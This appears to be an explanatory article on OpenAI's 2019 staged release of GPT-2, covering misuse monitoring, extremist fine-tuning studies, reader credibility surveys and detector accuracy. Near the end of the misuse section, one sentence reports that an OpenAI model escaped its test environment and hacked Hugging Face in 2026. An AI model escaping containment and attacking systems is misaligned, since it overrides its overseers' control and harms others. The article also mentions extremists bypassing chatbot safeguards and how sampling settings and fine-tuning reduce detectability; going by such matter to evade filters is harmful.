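# OpenAI's November 2019 release of the full GPT-2 model and its report on release strategies

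## What OpenAI released in November 2019 and why it had waited

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that writes text by predicting one word after another. OpenAI, a research organisation in San Francisco, announced it in February 2019 but published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text. OpenAI published larger versions one at a time over the next nine months. Nagel reported in *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* that the full model came out on 5 November 2019. OpenAI released it with a short post of findings and the second edition of a long report on the social impacts of such models.

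### GPT-2 and its weights

According to OpenAI's 14 February announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), GPT-2 learned simply to predict the next word of a text from all the words before it, using 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. To get pages of decent quality, OpenAI included only those linked to by users of the forum site Reddit, where the links had received at least three points of approval from other users. It called the collection WebText.

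The finished model takes in up to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A rule called a sampling method uses these probabilities to choose one token. The program adds that token to the text and repeats these steps, none of which checks whether a sentence is true.

Web pages contain summaries, translations and answered questions, so a model that predicts them well picks up some skill at those tasks. In the technical paper on GPT-2, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) tested the model on questions about a document. It matched or beat three of four comparison systems, although those systems had trained on more than 127,000 examples of the task and GPT-2 had trained on none. Its prose could stay coherent for a page or more, but it could also repeat itself, change the subject for no reason or describe fires burning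 under water. OpenAI needed a few tries to get a good sample, and on subjects covered heavily on the web, such as Brexit, about half the samples were reasonable.

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and they store what the model has learned. The largest GPT-2 has 1.5 billion (1.5B) parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor, GPT. Their final values, saved in a file, are the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model privately. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of texts until it writes in the style of those texts or on their subjects. In February, OpenAI gave the example of a version fine-tuned on Amazon reviews, which could write a review for a given product category and star rating.

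Withholding a model left OpenAI free to publish it later, whereas releasing the weights was irreversible. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can correct the model, restrict it or switch it off. It loses that control once the public can download them, because copies sit on private disks and other people's websites, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that there is no way to withdraw them all. In August 2025 OpenAI released its first open-weight models since GPT-2, and its *gpt-oss model card* warned that determined attackers could fine-tune such models for harm and that OpenAI would be unable to add protections or revoke access. GPT-2's weights stayed in circulation. The *GPT-2* download page on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, showed 10,125,941 downloads of the smallest version in a single month in 2026.

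### Nine months of staged release

In February OpenAI listed the misuses it had in mind: misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, automated abuse or faked posts on social media, and automated spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). People could already write all of these by hand, but a good text generator would make them cheap to produce. OpenAI therefore withheld the training data, the training code and the weights of all but the smallest model. It called the decision an experiment and admitted it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that some other groups could rebuild the model, but hoped that withholding it would keep the number of such groups small at first and give researchers time to discuss what to do. It promised to revisit the strategy publicly in six months and set no date for a full release.

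By May, OpenAI had adopted what it called staged release, publishing the models in ascending order of size and studying the effects between steps. It released the 355-million-parameter (355M) model, which it judged riskier than the smallest one but much less risky than the largest. It also thought many groups could already train a similar model. With the 355M model, OpenAI published roughly 250,000 sample texts for each combination of model size and sampling setting, including samples from the unreleased sizes. This let outsiders study the largest model's output before they could run it.

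| Date in 2019 | Weights published | Size on older pages | Published with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124M | 117M | Technical paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355M | 345M | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of WebText, a basic detection method |
| 20 August | 774M | 762M | First edition of the report, a template agreement for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5B | 1.5B | A detector for GPT-2's text, an updated model card, second edition of the report |

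The model labels differ because OpenAI originally miscounted the parameters, as it explained in a note with its code. The 117M and 345M models in the early posts and paper are the same as the 124M and 355M models.

In February, OpenAI had meant to keep the full model private until someone made a case for publishing it. In August, it made release the default, writing that it planned to release the largest model "in a few months" and that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774M model might change the plan. The evidence from that autumn should therefore be read as the result of a search for an objection strong enough to stop a release OpenAI had already planned.

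### The report and its authors

The report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, has fifteen authors, led by Irene Solaiman of OpenAI, where most of the others also worked. The outside authors included Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, Miles McCain of Politiwatch, and Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie of the Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies.

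The August edition covered the first six months and explained the release of the 774M model. It discussed misuse, detection, bias and publication norms, and ended by asking for comments that could inform the final decision. The November edition added a new threat assessment, new detection research and two appendices dated October 2019: a Cornell survey on how credible readers found GPT-2's news stories, and a Middlebury study of fine-tuning on extremist texts. It also included results from repeating the bias tests on the 1.5B model.

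The appendices are real outside research, but they fall short of an independent audit. The outside researchers were close to the project. Kreps, McCain, Newhouse and Blazakis had given feedback on drafts, according to the August acknowledgements, and by November all four were co-authors. OpenAI's standard agreement for partners who received a model limited them to approved uses, required an update every four weeks and gave OpenAI thirty days to review a manuscript before submission. OpenAI could refuse permission to publish only on safety grounds, not merely because a result was awkward.

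### The five findings of the November post

In the post that accompanied the weights, OpenAI reduced nine months of work to five findings:

1. People find GPT-2's text convincing, with a mean credibility score of 6.91 out of 10 for the 1.5B model in the Cornell survey, against 6.72 for the 774M model.
2. Extremist groups could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda, as the Middlebury researchers showed for four ideologies.
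3. Detection is hard, and OpenAI's own detector, which caught about 95% of the 1.5B model's text, was not accurate enough to use alone.
4. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far, although people had discussed using the model for spam and phishing.
5. Language models have biases, and researchers need common standards for studying them.

The last finding came from OpenAI's own small set of tests. The researchers gave the model the openings of sentences, collected at least 100 continuations of each, and read and categorized them. Continuations of a sentence about a criminal mostly described a man. Male victims were more often shot or beaten, while female victims more often suffered sexual or domestic violence. Police suspects were mostly described as "white" or "black", and sentences about God leaned heavily towards Christianity. When the researchers entered a sentence in Bangla,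 the model usually answered in English or gibberish. They found no statistically significant difference between the 774M and 1.5B models except in language preference, where the larger model produced Bangla and related languages more often, though seldom as real words. This is weak evidence that the two models were equally biased, because the tests could easily have missed a moderate difference. With about 100 continuations from each model, a share near one half would have to differ by about 14 percentage points to be statistically significant. The researchers called the results preliminary, noted that there was no standard way to measure bias and asked others to help build one. A group at the University of Oregon was already working with OpenAI on a larger set of such tests.

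In November, OpenAI revised its *GPT-2 model card* (2019), a short document dating from August that tells prospective users what the model is for and where it fails. The revision added the comparison between the two largest models and concluded that users should treat every size with similar caution. The model's main intended users were AI researchers and practitioners. OpenAI did not support any use that required the text to be true, because models like GPT-2 "do not distinguish fact from fiction". It also advised against putting the model into systems that deal with people unless the deployer had first studied the biases relevant to that use. OpenAI could not enforce these recommendations on anyone who had downloaded the weights.

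### Why OpenAI went ahead

OpenAI weighed the risks of release against the uses that people had already found for the smaller models. It pointed to Deep TabNine, a tool that completes lines of computer code, and to research on dialogue systems. Hugging Face ran a website where writers could ask GPT-2 to continue their drafts, and a programmer, Nick Walton, built the text adventure game AI Dungeon on the model. Other projects tried it on poetry, grammar correction and medical questions. OpenAI expected similar benefits from larger versions. This was a reasonable guess, but nearly all of this work used models that were already public, so it didn't show how much the last doubling in size would add.

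The lack of visible misuse had the same limitation. Before November, the largest GPT-2 model that anyone could download from OpenAI was the 774M version, which had been public for eleven weeks. The lack of misuse was therefore some evidence about the smaller models in their first months, but weaker evidence about the 1.5B model over the years its weights would remain available. OpenAI also acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

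OpenAI relied more openly on the credibility scores. It wrote that the small gain over the 774M model made it "more inclined to release the 1.5B model". That is the right comparison for a single release decision, since the 774M model was already public and nobody could withdraw it. But when a developer releases models in stages, each stage becomes the baseline for the next, so a series of small increases can each pass even if the total increase would have made the developer hesitate. The 1.5B model scored well above the 355M model, which had been the largest public version until August.

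OpenAI said it was publishing the weights to help people detect synthetic text. With the model, researchers can generate as much text as they need to train a detector, using any sampling method. OpenAI had found that detectors became more accurate and robust when they trained on the output of larger models. It also acknowledged that adversaries could use its published detector to learn how to evade it. In the August edition of its report, OpenAI had answered a similar argument for release from another research group by observing that releasing a model enables misuse as well as defence. Its position in November was therefore that the benefits of release now outweighed the risk of misuse, although that risk remained.

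By August 2019 the chip company NVIDIA had trained a model of the GPT-2 type with 8.3 billion parameters, and in November OpenAI noted that language models larger than its own had come out since August. Withholding GPT-2 protects very little if a propagandist can download a larger model elsewhere. But size is only a rough guide to a model's potential for misuse. OpenAI's report on release strategies said that nobody yet knew how to compare this potential between two models with different strengths, especially after fine-tuning.

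OpenAI could have abandoned the staged release once larger models were available, but it finished the process to give other developers "a test case of a full staged release process". This reason had little to do with how dangerous GPT-2 was. OpenAI expected later models to pose harder problems and wanted a complete example on record while the stakes were still fairly low.

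## Evidence of misuse: monitoring of forums and fine-tuning on extremist texts

When OpenAI released the full model, it had two kinds of evidence about misuse. Its staff had looked for people planning or attempting to misuse GPT-2 and had found little. Terrorism researchers had also deliberately tried to misuse the model and succeeded.

### Who might misuse GPT-2, and where OpenAI looked

Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, sorted potential misusers into three tiers by skill and resources:

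- Low-skilled people with few resources, who act out of ideology or curiosity.
- Moderately skilled programmers who are able and willing to build a malicious product, such as a tool for web spam.
- "Advanced persistent threats", the security industry's name for highly skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as those that states sponsor.

OpenAI's example of low-skilled misuse was Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016. Users bombarded it with offensive phrases until it produced offensive posts, and Microsoft removed it. GPT-2 does not learn from the people who use it, so OpenAI thought such poisoning unlikely, though anyone could still steer the model with a malicious prompt. Programmers could do more, such as generating fake news articles or running spambots on forums. Developers had already shared tools that connected GPT-2 to Reddit and to the chat service Discord,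 where many malicious groups organize. OpenAI judged that turning such tools into a working malicious application would be slow, and rated the immediate risk as minimal. State-level groups had the best means and the strongest motive, but OpenAI said it could not devote significant resources to fighting them and left them mostly to governments and specialist firms.

OpenAI's staff monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organizing hate movements, because people often coordinate such campaigns in the open. They treated public discussion of misuse as an early sign of private efforts. They also consulted security experts and policymakers in defence and intelligence.

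After the February announcement, Solaiman and colleagues saw people discussing how to misuse GPT-2. These people showed little understanding of machine learning, and OpenAI thought press coverage had prompted the discussion, which had declined by the release of the 355M model in mid-May. The researchers saw a few people publicly state explicit plans, but they found nobody clearly sharing malicious code and no large-scale misuse. In a threat assessment added in November, they also reported some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, which depend on sending huge numbers of messages that seldom work. They again found nobody writing code or documentation. They concluded that less skilled actors were a less immediate threat than OpenAI had previously thought.

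However, Solaiman and colleagues reported that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. They did not name the governments or describe the experiments, which may have been harmless.

### How much the silence was worth

Finding no misuse is stronger evidence that none is happening if the monitors were likely to notice it. Let p be the probability, before anyone looks, that some misuse is under way, and d the probability that the monitors would notice it if it were. After they have looked and found nothing, the probability of misuse falls to p(1 − d) / (1 − pd). Suppose, for illustration, that p is 20%. Finding nothing lowers the probability to about 5% if the monitors would catch four cases in five, but only to about 19% if they would catch one in twenty.

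Forum monitoring would probably detect misuse by low-skilled actors, since they talk in the open. It is less likely to detect misuse by state-level groups, and Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that their monitoring did not rule out work by sophisticated criminals or nation states.

The monitoring period was also short. OpenAI itself said that building a working malicious tool around GPT-2 was slow. If so, one would expect to see little misuse in the eleven weeks after the 774M model's release, even if somebody had started building such a tool.

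OpenAI replied that withholding the largest model would not stop a determined person, who could replicate it because OpenAI had already described GPT-2 and released the smaller versions. Students at the Technical University of Munich and at Brown University had independently replicated it, and the Brown group had published its version.

The replication argument and the monitoring argument each cover a weakness in the other. The monitors could not see state-level groups, but OpenAI's release gave those groups little because they could train their own model. Low-skilled actors could not train one, and the monitors could see that they were making no visible progress. Both arguments are harder to apply to moderately skilled programmers. Some could have built their own GPT-2, as the students did, but far more could download a finished one, and Solaiman and colleagues expected staged release to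 mainly affect the low and middle tiers. For those programmers, the case for release rested on a few months without malicious code on public forums.

This evidence was thin, but the release was still a reasonable bet because GPT-2 was not very good. It was a poor tool for spammers because it was still difficult to produce convincing template messages without a person checking them. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as text generators became more reliable and coherent, so the lack of evidence of misuse on forums in 2019 would not have justified releasing a much stronger model.

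### CTEC's fine-tuning study

The three Middlebury researchers, from the Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism (CTEC), asked what would happen if extremists did try to misuse GPT-2. They were less worried about fake news than about commentary. Extremists like to flood forums and the discussions under popular videos, and posts written for that purpose need only roughly respond to the ones before them. CTEC thought extremists could use a model with the right slant to introduce potential recruits to an ideology, or to signal to existing members by inserting very extreme text into ordinary conversations.

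The researchers assembled four sets of texts, one for each ideology. The white supremacist set consisted of manifestos by people who had committed or attempted mass shootings. The jihadist set consisted of translated speeches by the leader of the Islamic State. The anarchist set included issues of a radical environmentalist magazine. For Marxist-Leninism, they relied mainly on older works of political philosophy because recent writing by non-state groups was rare. They fine-tuned a separate model on each set.

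The researchers generated about 50 outputs from each model, all beginning with the same neutral opening, an unfinished sentence about the greatest danger facing the world. They fed the last sentence of the model's answer back in as the next prompt, did this three times, and joined the four pieces to see whether the model would keep to its theme over a longer text. They also collected several dozen unprompted samples from each model.

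CTEC used vocabulary as a proxy for ideology because it had no reliable way to score ideology directly. The researchers first identified the most distinctive words in each model's output, scoring a word higher if it was common in that output and lower if it was common in the others. Unmodified GPT-2 produced a mixture of subjects, whereas the fine-tuned models' distinctive words matched their ideologies. The researchers then ran a topic model, an algorithm that groups texts by the words that tend to occur together, and set it to find four topics. The outputs clustered clearly by ideology.

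A second topic model gave a less clear result. One of its four word lists is clearly Marxist-Leninist and another is clearly jihadist. The third consists largely of everyday words such as "say", "time" and "make", and the fourth combines "european" and "nation" with "anarchist". CTEC acknowledged that right-wing extremism did not stand out as a separate topic.

The vocabulary test is also rather easy to pass. A program that shuffled sentences copied from the training texts would pass it easily, and CTEC described no check for copying. Word counts also can't be used to tell whether a text argues for its supposed cause. One output from the white supremacist model contained several sentences attacking Christianity before it returned to the usual targets. CTEC traced this to a manifesto whose author set out his opponents' arguments to rebut them. CTEC's printed anarchist sample is a fairly conventional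 passage about income inequality, and the jihadist one lapses into nonsense.

The researchers read the outputs as well as counting words, and found them mostly consistent with the source texts. This is decent evidence that a small group could make GPT-2 write in the style of a chosen ideology. The researchers rented a modestly powered machine to mimic what a group without a state sponsor could afford. They also found that an existing detector usually missed the fine-tuned text.

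The researchers did not test whether anyone found the text persuasive or compare it with the work of human propagandists, who were already producing plenty, and they observed no extremist group using GPT-2. They also did not compare different sizes of the model, so their study could not show how much danger the 1.5B release would add to what people could already do with the 774M version. OpenAI went slightly beyond the evidence in its November post, *GPT-2 1.5B release*, when it summarized the study as showing that extremist groups "can use GPT-2 for misuse", because the misuse in the study was the work of three specialists using carefully chosen texts.

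Together, the study and the monitoring suggest that extremists in 2019 mostly lacked the interest or know-how to use GPT-2, since the model was capable enough for crude propaganda. These obstacles are less reassuring than a technical limit because both can disappear without any warning on a forum. OpenAI was still using this kind of adversarial test in 2025, when it fine-tuned its own open-weight models for harmful purposes before releasing them.

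### Prompts replace fine-tuning

Using a text generator soon required less technical skill. In their 2019 report, Solaiman and colleagues had predicted that somebody would eventually build a simple public interface for one, and called this a substantial threat because it would help unskilled people. In June 2020 OpenAI opened such an interface, giving selected developers and researchers access to GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor. However, OpenAI kept the weights private and could set rules for use and revoke access.

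CTEC repeated its exercise through this interface. In *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, McGuffie and Newhouse (2020) needed only a few examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning. With GPT-2, they had needed a large collection of manifestos and hours of training, and the fine-tuned model sounded like a manifesto whatever they asked of it and could not easily switch to another ideology.

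Their clearest experiment concerned QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret cabal of powerful people. GPT-3 gave neutral and mostly accurate answers to plain questions about it. But when the researchers put three question-and-answer pairs written from a believer's point of view before the same questions, the model answered as a believer. It could also imitate the threads of a neo-Nazi forum, with several voices, and write extremist text in Russian. To avoid cherry-picking, the researchers took their examples from the first or second attempt at each prompt.

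This made misuse easier and removed much of the reassurance that OpenAI had drawn from the forum users' lack of technical knowledge. But McGuffie and Newhouse judged the text themselves, as CTEC had in 2019, without independent readers. They considered OpenAI's controls on GPT-3 strong and worried more about unregulated copies. Open-weight models much more capable than GPT-3, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, have since become public, so the unregulated use that McGuffie and Newhouse feared is now possible.

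In 2019, CTEC planned to survey experts and lay readers on whether they could tell real extremist texts from fake ones. Baele, Naserian and Katz (2024), in *Is AI-Generated Extremism Credible?*, ran a similar test on experts, using imitations of Islamic State magazine paragraphs and of posts from incel forums, where men blame women for their lack of sexual relationships. The experts were academics who had published peer-reviewed analyses of these kinds of language.

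Some of the results appear in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremism*, a guide from CREST, a British research centre on security threats. In one task, the experts judged whether texts came from the group in question, without knowing that a model had written some of them. They attributed the fake Islamic State paragraphs to the Islamic State in 87% of their ratings, one percentage point more often than the genuine ones. In another task, after the researchers warned them about synthetic text, the experts did only slightly better than guessing and had little confidence in their answers.

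These numbers are striking, but people had helped to make the texts. The model produced a lot of junk, and most of what remained became credible only after someone who knew the group's jargon had corrected small errors, such as places in the wrong country. Longer texts needed more correction. CREST therefore said the danger was that a propagandist with a model could produce much more in the same time. The experiment measured whether the texts looked authentic. It did not measure whether they would persuade anyone, which experts in extremist language are poorly placed to judge.

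### The misuse that OpenAI met

Running an interface for GPT-3 let OpenAI see what people asked the model to do, whereas in 2019 it could only read what they said on forums. OpenAI reported in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that it had detected and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3. The increase from no strong evidence to hundreds of cases therefore reflects both better monitoring and a better model, and nobody can work out how much each contributed.

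The kinds of misuse also surprised the company, which had prepared mainly for political disinformation but kept finding others, such as spam for dubious medical products and role-played racist fantasies. The scattered talk of spam in 2019 had thus been a better guide to later misuse than OpenAI's worries about influence campaigns. OpenAI had also capped the length of generated texts, because earlier propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand. A pilot study found that the cap had little effect on rule-breaking, and the company came to think that short posts boosting misleading content might be the greater risk.

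Later reports describe people adding AI to schemes they already knew how to run. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes fraudulent job applicants who tried to use AI at every step of getting hired. The October edition covered hacking. People made innocent-looking requests and probably put the results to malicious use elsewhere, but OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given attackers new offensive capabilities. That finding is already dated, because in 2026 an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*.

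State-linked propaganda, the biggest worry in 2019, did materialize. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described one Russian and one Iranian campaign whose accounts the company had banned. The Russian operators ran a sham research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reported that local staff, apparently unaware of whom they worked for, had written much of the centre's published material. The operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, but they mostly used it to write reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them creating campaign content, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The Iranian campaign used seven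 invented journalists and nearly 100 articles, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

A hundred articles is far fewer than the mass of machine-written news that OpenAI had feared in February 2019. The Russian campaign was still serious, and OpenAI rated it Category 5, higher than any operation it had previously disrupted. But its strength seems to have come more from real employees and forged documents than from the volume of text.

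OpenAI found these cases because the operators used its service, where it could read their prompts. The operators' reports to their bosses also exposed campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia, as Huo noted in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). OpenAI could not see the prompts if a state ran an open-weight model on its own computers, so the company's reports provide little evidence of how often that happens.

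Another study, unlike CTEC's, compared AI-assisted propaganda with the same propagandists' earlier work. According to PsyPost's *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility*, researchers examined a real Russian propaganda site and found that the diversity of its topics nearly doubled after it adopted AI. They then had 880 American adults read articles about the invasion of Ukraine from either before or after the change. The two groups did not differ significantly in how far they agreed with an article's thesis or how credible they found the site. The AI therefore let the site cover a wider range of topics without a detectable loss of persuasiveness, although the survey was taken straight after reading and cannot show whether any change in views lasted.

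### Extremists and AI since 2019

Extremists have been slower to adopt generative AI than CTEC's experiments might suggest. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 handbook chapter, Baele called their uses of it "sporadic and disjointed" and found no coherent strategy behind them. Supporters of the Islamic State have used AI to transcribe and translate its statements, and al-Qaeda's propagandists have used it to make fake news videos. Many of the other examples are images. Baele also pointed out that some groups have reason to hold back. A cleric, for instance, loses authority if his followers learn that a machine wrote his theology.

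The closest case to CTEC's scenario came in 2022, when Yannic Kilcher, a developer and YouTuber, fine-tuned a language model on three years of posts from a notoriously extreme board on the forum site 4chan. His bot added tens of thousands of posts to the same board, and regular users took a long time to work out what was happening. This showed that one person could flood a real forum with passable extremist text. However, Kilcher was not acting for an extremist group, and the board's users already held such views, so the episode provides little evidence about recruitment. The following year, 4chan users turned Meta's language model LLaMA into an antisemitic chatbot.

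The Decoder has since mentioned a recent study which found that terrorist groups already use every major chatbot and bypass the safeguards when necessary. If that is right, "sporadic" may soon be an outdated description of extremists' use of AI, but more frequent use would not mean that AI has made them more effective. Broekaert and Clarke, writing about the Islamic State, accepted that social media had helped extremists recruit for years, but criticized the habit of assuming that each new technology must transform terrorism or radicalize people en masse.

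None of the cases in Baele's list involved GPT-2. But the list is illustrative, and it covers extremists rather than spammers, who had more use for generated text and less reason to care about its quality. No company kept logs when people ran GPT-2 privately after November 2019, and much of what they posted would have looked like ordinary bad writing.

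## How readers judged GPT-2's text and how well software detected it

The harm from GPT-2's text depends on whether readers believe it and whether websites can filter it out. By November 2019, OpenAI had evidence on both points from a survey of readers by Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain and from tests of several detectors that OpenAI had built.

### The Cornell survey

The survey that Solaiman and colleagues published started from a New York Times article about North Korea's ambassador to the United Nations, who had warned the United States over its seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. OpenAI gave the article's first sentence to the 355M, 774M and 1.5B models and generated 300 stories with each. A short program then removed advertisements, invitations to subscribe and unfinished last sentences. Nobody removed the bad stories, so readers saw roughly what a propagandist would get from the model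 without human editing.

Kreps and McCain recruited about 200 people per model on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was on scales from 1 to 4. The researchers added the three ratings and rescaled the total to run from 1 to 10. The mean score was 6.07 for the 355M model, 6.72 for the 774M model and 6.91 for the 1.5B model.

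The three ratings add up to between 3 and 12, so if the rescaling is linear, the credibility score is the total minus 2. The 1.5B model's score of 6.91 then corresponds to a total of 8.91, or about 2.97 out of 4 per question, where 3 meant "somewhat" believable, accurate or clear. That is respectable for unchecked text, but "somewhat" is weaker than OpenAI's headline that people found the text convincing.

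The gain from the 774M to the 1.5B model, which OpenAI cited in favour of release, was 0.19 points, equivalent to about one reader in five raising one of their three answers by one step. The difference was not statistically significant, but Kreps and McCain presumed that it would be with more readers. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, a figure assumed here for illustration, the true gain could plausibly be anything from slightly below zero to nearly 0.6, almost as large as the step from 355M to 774M. A survey would then need about 1,700 readers per model to have a good chance of confirming a real gain of 0.19. OpenAI could fairly say that the increase seemed low, but the survey was too small to rule out a larger one.

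The survey was also too small to support the report's second claim, that the 1.5B model's advantage lay mainly in its best stories. In groups of 200, 38 readers gave the 1.5B model a 9 or a 10 and 28 gave the 774M model one of those scores, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The research's published *Appendix* (2020) reports a test comparing the whole distribution of scores, which found no significant difference between the two models.

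Kreps and McCain surveyed readers about one model after another, but they ran all three surveys on 16 and 17 October 2019, so any news about North Korea in between probably had little effect on the comparison. Using a single topic is a bigger problem, because few Americans know much about North Korean shipping. Readers might have been harder to fool about their own town or favourite sport. Every story also opened with a true sentence by a professional journalist, which presumably lent some credibility to the rest.

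The readers' comments help to explain why the scores were so close. One reader noticed that a story by the 355M model described two nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. But many people explained errors away, or noticed that a story had no sources and still found it plausible. One reader of a story by the 1.5B model wrote that all bets were off with Trump as president. Solaiman and colleagues reported that the models differed more in perceived accuracy than in believability or clarity, and that believability mattered more to readers. If so, the credibility score is a rather imprecise way to compare models, because readers tended to forgive the mistakes that a better model avoids.

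### Comparisons with real news

The October survey included no human-written article, so 6.91 can't be compared with a score for real journalism. Kreps and McCain had compared generated stories with a real article in July. *Not Your Father’s Bots*, their Foreign Affairs article reprinted in Majalla, describes how they generated 20 continuations of the ship story with the publicly available model and chose the three most convincing. They showed 500 people the first two paragraphs of the Times article, followed by either one of the three fakes or the rest of the original. Depending on the story, 58% to 72% of readers found the fake credible, compared with 83% for the original. About a quarter said they would share the real article on social media, and readers were about as willing to share the least credible fake.

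Different accounts of this research give different numbers. In August OpenAI quoted the 72% for the best of the three fakes and called GPT-2's text "almost as convincing" as the Times. Solaiman and colleagues gave about 66% for the same model, which fits an average over the three stories. They gave about 75% for hand-picked stories from the two larger models and described this as statistically similar to real Times articles. That is eight points below the 83% from July, but with only about 100 readers per story, a gap of that size could be noise. "Statistically similar" here means that the researchers did not detect a difference, though one may well have existed.

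Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020) concluded in *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* that people are "largely incapable of distinguishing between AI- and human-generated text". Their questionnaires do not support this, because they asked whether a story was credible and whether readers would share it, but not who or what had written it. A reader can believe a story and still suspect that a machine wrote it. None of the October readers volunteered that a machine might have written their story, but in 2019 very few people would have thought of it. Brundage worked for OpenAI, though Kreps paid for the research from her own funds.

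The same paper also describes an experiment testing whether the text changed readers' minds. In September 2019, 1,506 people read a story about migrants travelling towards the US border. Some read an original from the Huffington Post, the Associated Press or Fox News, and others read a continuation by the 1.5B model, with or without a warning that the article might be misleading or machine-written. Kreps and colleagues found that people were more inclined to believe stories that suited their politics, and that the warning lowered credibility in some cases. No version changed readers' views on immigration.

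This was a fairly hard test of GPT-2, since most Americans had already made up their minds about immigration. Even the hand-picked stories were quite strange. The continuation of the Fox article refers to law enforcement inside NASA, and the Associated Press one turns to the president of Ukraine. Reading an odd story once is also very different from months of repeated exposure. Still, the test is useful to set against the credibility scores, which measure only the first step towards persuasion.

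### Counting words and training detectors

A reader who finds a text credible may still recognize that a machine wrote it. Solaiman and colleagues reviewed research by Daphne Ippolito and others in which Mechanical Turk workers did about as well as chance at identifying machine-written text, while students who had first worked through several examples did much better. Gehrmann and others built a tool, GLTR, that highlights words according to how likely a language model was to choose them. With it, untrained people's detection rate rose from 54% to 72%.

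The sampling method also affected how easily text was detected. Under plain sampling, the program picks each word according to the model's probabilities, so it occasionally picks an odd one. Top-K sampling allows only the K most likely words, often 40. Nucleus sampling keeps the most likely words until their probabilities add up to a set share, such as 90%, so the number of candidates varies from word to word. Top-K text was the hardest for people to recognize, presumably because it contains few odd words, but the easiest for software to detect, because human writers choose words less predictably.

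OpenAI's simplest detector shows this clearly. It counts single words and pairs of words, gives more weight to the distinctive ones, and uses a standard statistical method (logistic regression) to decide whether the pattern looks human. Clark, Radford and Wu reported these accuracies, where guessing would score 50%:

| Model that wrote the text | Plain sampling | Top-K sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 124M | 88% | 97% |
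| 355M | 89% | 95% |
| 774M | 77% | 94% |
| 1.5B | 74% | 93% |

Under Top-K sampling, GPT-2 used too many pronouns and too few proper nouns, which simple word counts can detect. Under plain sampling, the larger models left fewer such traces. OpenAI also tried classifying texts by the total probability that GPT-2 assigned to them, but this worked less well than counting words.

The detector that OpenAI published in November was much better. OpenAI made it by fine-tuning a language model called RoBERTa on human-written web pages and GPT-2's output. RoBERTa fills in missing words using the text on both sides, so it can't write like GPT-2, but it is good at classifying text. The detector classified the 1.5B model's text with about 95% accuracy and beat detectors of equivalent size that OpenAI had built from GPT-2 itself. This result went against the argument of Rowan Zellers and his colleagues,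 who had built a news-writing model called GROVER, that the best defence against a text generator was the generator itself.

That 95% depended heavily on how OpenAI trained the detector. The test used 5,000 human texts and 5,000 by GPT-2, each about a page long. These are the results for the 1.5B model's text when the detector had trained on that same model's output:

| Sampling method in training | Tested on plain | Tested on Top-K | Tested on nucleus |
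|---|---|---|---|
| Top-K | 50.2% | 99.1% | 73.3% |
| Nucleus | 94.4% | 96.4% | 96.0% |

A developer who trained and tested a detector only on Top-K text would have reported 99% accuracy, but the detector would have been useless against plain sampling. Training on nucleus samples lowered accuracy on Top-K text by a few percentage points but made the detector far more robust. OpenAI could choose the right training data because it knew which sampling methods its tests would include, but the people running a website don't know what settings a spammer will use. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) is devoted to this problem, which has persisted since GPT-2.

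Short texts are also harder to detect. The RoBERTa detector needed about 70 English words to pass 90% accuracy, and the word-counting detector was about 15 points less accurate on texts of 500 characters. Many forum comments and most social media posts are shorter than that, and large-scale automated abuse would consist of such texts.

Fine-tuning made GPT-2's text harder to detect. When Clark and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.5B model on Amazon reviews, the word-counting detector's rate on Top-K text fell from 92.7% to 70.2%. About half of the fall occurred because the reviews were short, and the rest presumably came from the change in style and subject. OpenAI found that mixing sampling methods in the training data helped the RoBERTa detector identify fine-tuned text, but anyone with a copy of the weights can fine-tune the model on new material.

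### Why 95% is too low

OpenAI measured the 95% accuracy on equal numbers of human and synthetic texts. Most websites in 2019 had far more human text, so a larger share of the posts flagged there would be false alarms. If a site receives a million posts, 1% of them synthetic, a detector that is right 95% of the time on both kinds flags 9,500 of the 10,000 synthetic posts. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 990,000 human posts, or 49,500, so people wrote about five out of six flagged posts.

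In August OpenAI had said that a deployed detector would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate.

| Accuracy on both kinds of text | Synthetic posts flagged | Human posts flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 84% |
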